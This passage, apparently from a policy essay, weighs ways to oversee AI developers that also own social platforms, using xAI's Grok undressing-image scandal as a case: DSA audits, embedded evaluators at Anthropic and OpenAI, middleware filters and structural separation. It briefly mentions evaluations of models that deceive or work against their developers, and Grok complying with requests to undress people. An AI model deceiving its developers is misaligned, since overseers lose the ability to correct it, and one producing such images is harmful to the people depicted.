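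The market for DSA audits is also small. Three firms carried out nearly all of the first round, and the rules on conflicts of interest could exclude any of them from a particular platform, so a lottery might have only one or two eligible firms to choose from. Platforms could also object that a firm picked at random won't understand their systems. A list of firms vetted by the Commission would deal with that objection, and a guaranteed fee might persuade more firms to join the list. Meta's settlement with the American states is a compromise in which the two sides choose the auditor together.

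The Commission could try this before asking lawmakers to change the DSA. Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in the experiment and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Only about 20 companies are audited, too few for a comparable trial, but the Commission could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests and publish any differences in the results.

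### Outside evaluators inside the developer

A DSA audit covers the past year, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine models during training. Neither company owns an established social platform, so their programs are a test of outside access to a developer, but not of oversight when one company owns both the model and the platform.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedded evaluator programs. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, notes that outsiders have often seen a model only shortly before its release. By then a dangerous model may already have caused harm inside the company. Some risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone.

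Grok fits this argument quite well. Someone who tested it in December 2025 could have found out what images it would generate, but not that, according to former staff, xAI had changed the model's training months earlier.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and much the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one. The company compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

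OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. The terms differ a good deal, even within OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
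| Redaction | Anthropic can redact sensitive information in set categories | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

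METR's first report under its arrangement with Anthropic shows how these rights work in practice. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

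METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it listed important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than the undisclosed omissions in X's risk reports, but readers still have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the best evidence.

OpenAI's program attracted more criticism, partly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce does not have comparable access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the agreement provides. Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, so redactions can't hide them from everyone in authority.

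Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. An employee who isn't on an approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program as voluntary but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He adds that the work of one participant, Goodfire, looks much like ordinary contract work because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

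A more basic criticism is that the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, whereas an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

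Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, but Anthropic can still take back any power those terms give METR, which a law could prevent. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would prevent a company from expelling an evaluator for a critical report, but friendships in a small profession would still need conflict-of-interest rules like those for accountants.

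If xAI had given outside evaluators good access in the summer of 2025, they might have learned how readily Grok complied with requests to undress people. They could have published a warning before X added the edit button, or at least disclosed that xAI had redacted one, but they could not have stopped the launch.

Evaluators would also have needed the right assignment. METR's report on Anthropic is about how fast AI is speeding up research, and most of the work at OpenAI concerns models that deceive or work against their developers. An evaluator with a similar assignment could spend months at xAI and never test how Grok responds when a user asks for a picture of a classmate. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that someone who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. For Grok, that software includes a social network with hundreds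 of millions of posts a day. Because SpaceX owns both the model and the platform, one agreement with the company could give an evaluator access to both.

### Letting users choose the filter

Under the mildest proposal, users would choose which companies do the checking. In 2020 a Stanford University working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed middleware, software from independent companies that would operate between the platform and the user, ranking, labelling or hiding posts as the user prefers. An X user might get her feed from a newspaper and her filter for sexual images from a women's organisation.

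Bluesky, a smaller social network, already lets people choose feeds and labelling services built by outsiders. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on a profile of the user, but the platforms design that feed themselves.

Middleware would have done little about Grok's images, because a filter hides a picture only from the people who have installed it. A filter on her own account would hardly have helped a woman shown in one of the images, though it might have kept her from finding out about it. Filter companies would also have had a lot to examine, since Grok's account posted an average of about 340 images a minute at the height of the scandal.

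Middleware is a better answer to worries about ranking. If X used Grok to promote its owner's opinions, a user who noticed could change feeds without leaving the platform or asking a regulator to decide which opinions deserved more attention. Middleware therefore avoids most of the free speech objection to the DSA. But many users would never notice the promotion, and most would probably keep the standard feed, just as few families use Snapchat's parental controls.

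Privacy is the usual objection. To rank a user's feed, an outside company may need to read posts that friends meant only for that user. A platform could limit outside companies to public posts, or let their software run on the user's phone without sending anything back. Both are feasible, but the first would leave the private parts of the platform under the owner's control, and the second might be slow. Outside companies also need income, and if the platform pays them, they will have the same conflict of interest as its auditors.

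### Repairs, responsibility and security

The drawbacks of structural separation are greatest when a fault lies in the model itself, because the platform's owner has to wait for the developer to retrain it. Functional separation would keep retraining within the group, but separate managers would have to agree on it, causing some delay. Assigned auditors, embedded evaluators and middleware don't reduce the company's ability to repair its model.

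How much this matters depends on whether the owner wants to fix the fault. X was slow to restrict Grok, and a supplier with a contractual deadline might have acted faster. But an integrated company probably has the advantage when the fault is an honest mistake that the owner wants to correct, as many faults in AI systems are.

Separate companies can also blame each other when something goes wrong, and a company with a favourable report from outside reviewers can cite it as an excuse. The law can prevent much of this by holding the platform responsible for any AI it offers, whoever made the model, as British data protection law did with Snap and My AI.

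Some proposals create security risks, while others are meant to reduce them. If a platform and its chatbot have different owners, a private photograph that a user asks the chatbot to edit goes to a second company. An embedded evaluator may see unreleased models and trade secrets, so the developer has a legitimate reason to screen the evaluator's staff, but it could also use screening as an excuse to reject the most critical ones. TikTok's joint venture, by contrast, was created because American officials saw common ownership itself as the security risk. Separation can therefore make people's data more or less safe, depending on which company they have more reason to distrust.

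### Where the model ends and the platform begins

Any rule that separates the model from the platform has to define both. This is fairly easy for a chatbot, which can switch from one supplier's model to another's, but much harder for the system that ranks posts. The European Commission is investigating X's use of Grok to choose the posts people see. If a separation rule gave all AI models to the developer, the developer would run X's feed, and X would keep little more than its stored posts and a moderation team. If the rule let X keep its ranking system, X would still be developing AI and could use what it learned to build another chatbot.

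TikTok's joint venture splits the ranking system itself. This is possible because ByteDance still runs TikTok in other countries and so has a reason to maintain the code. X has no comparable second platform.

Lawmakers could instead use the AI Act's category of general-purpose models and bar large platforms from owning them. X would lose Grok but could keep an ordinary ranking system. It could also still build an undressing tool, since that requires only a small image editor that alters people's clothes, not a general-purpose model.
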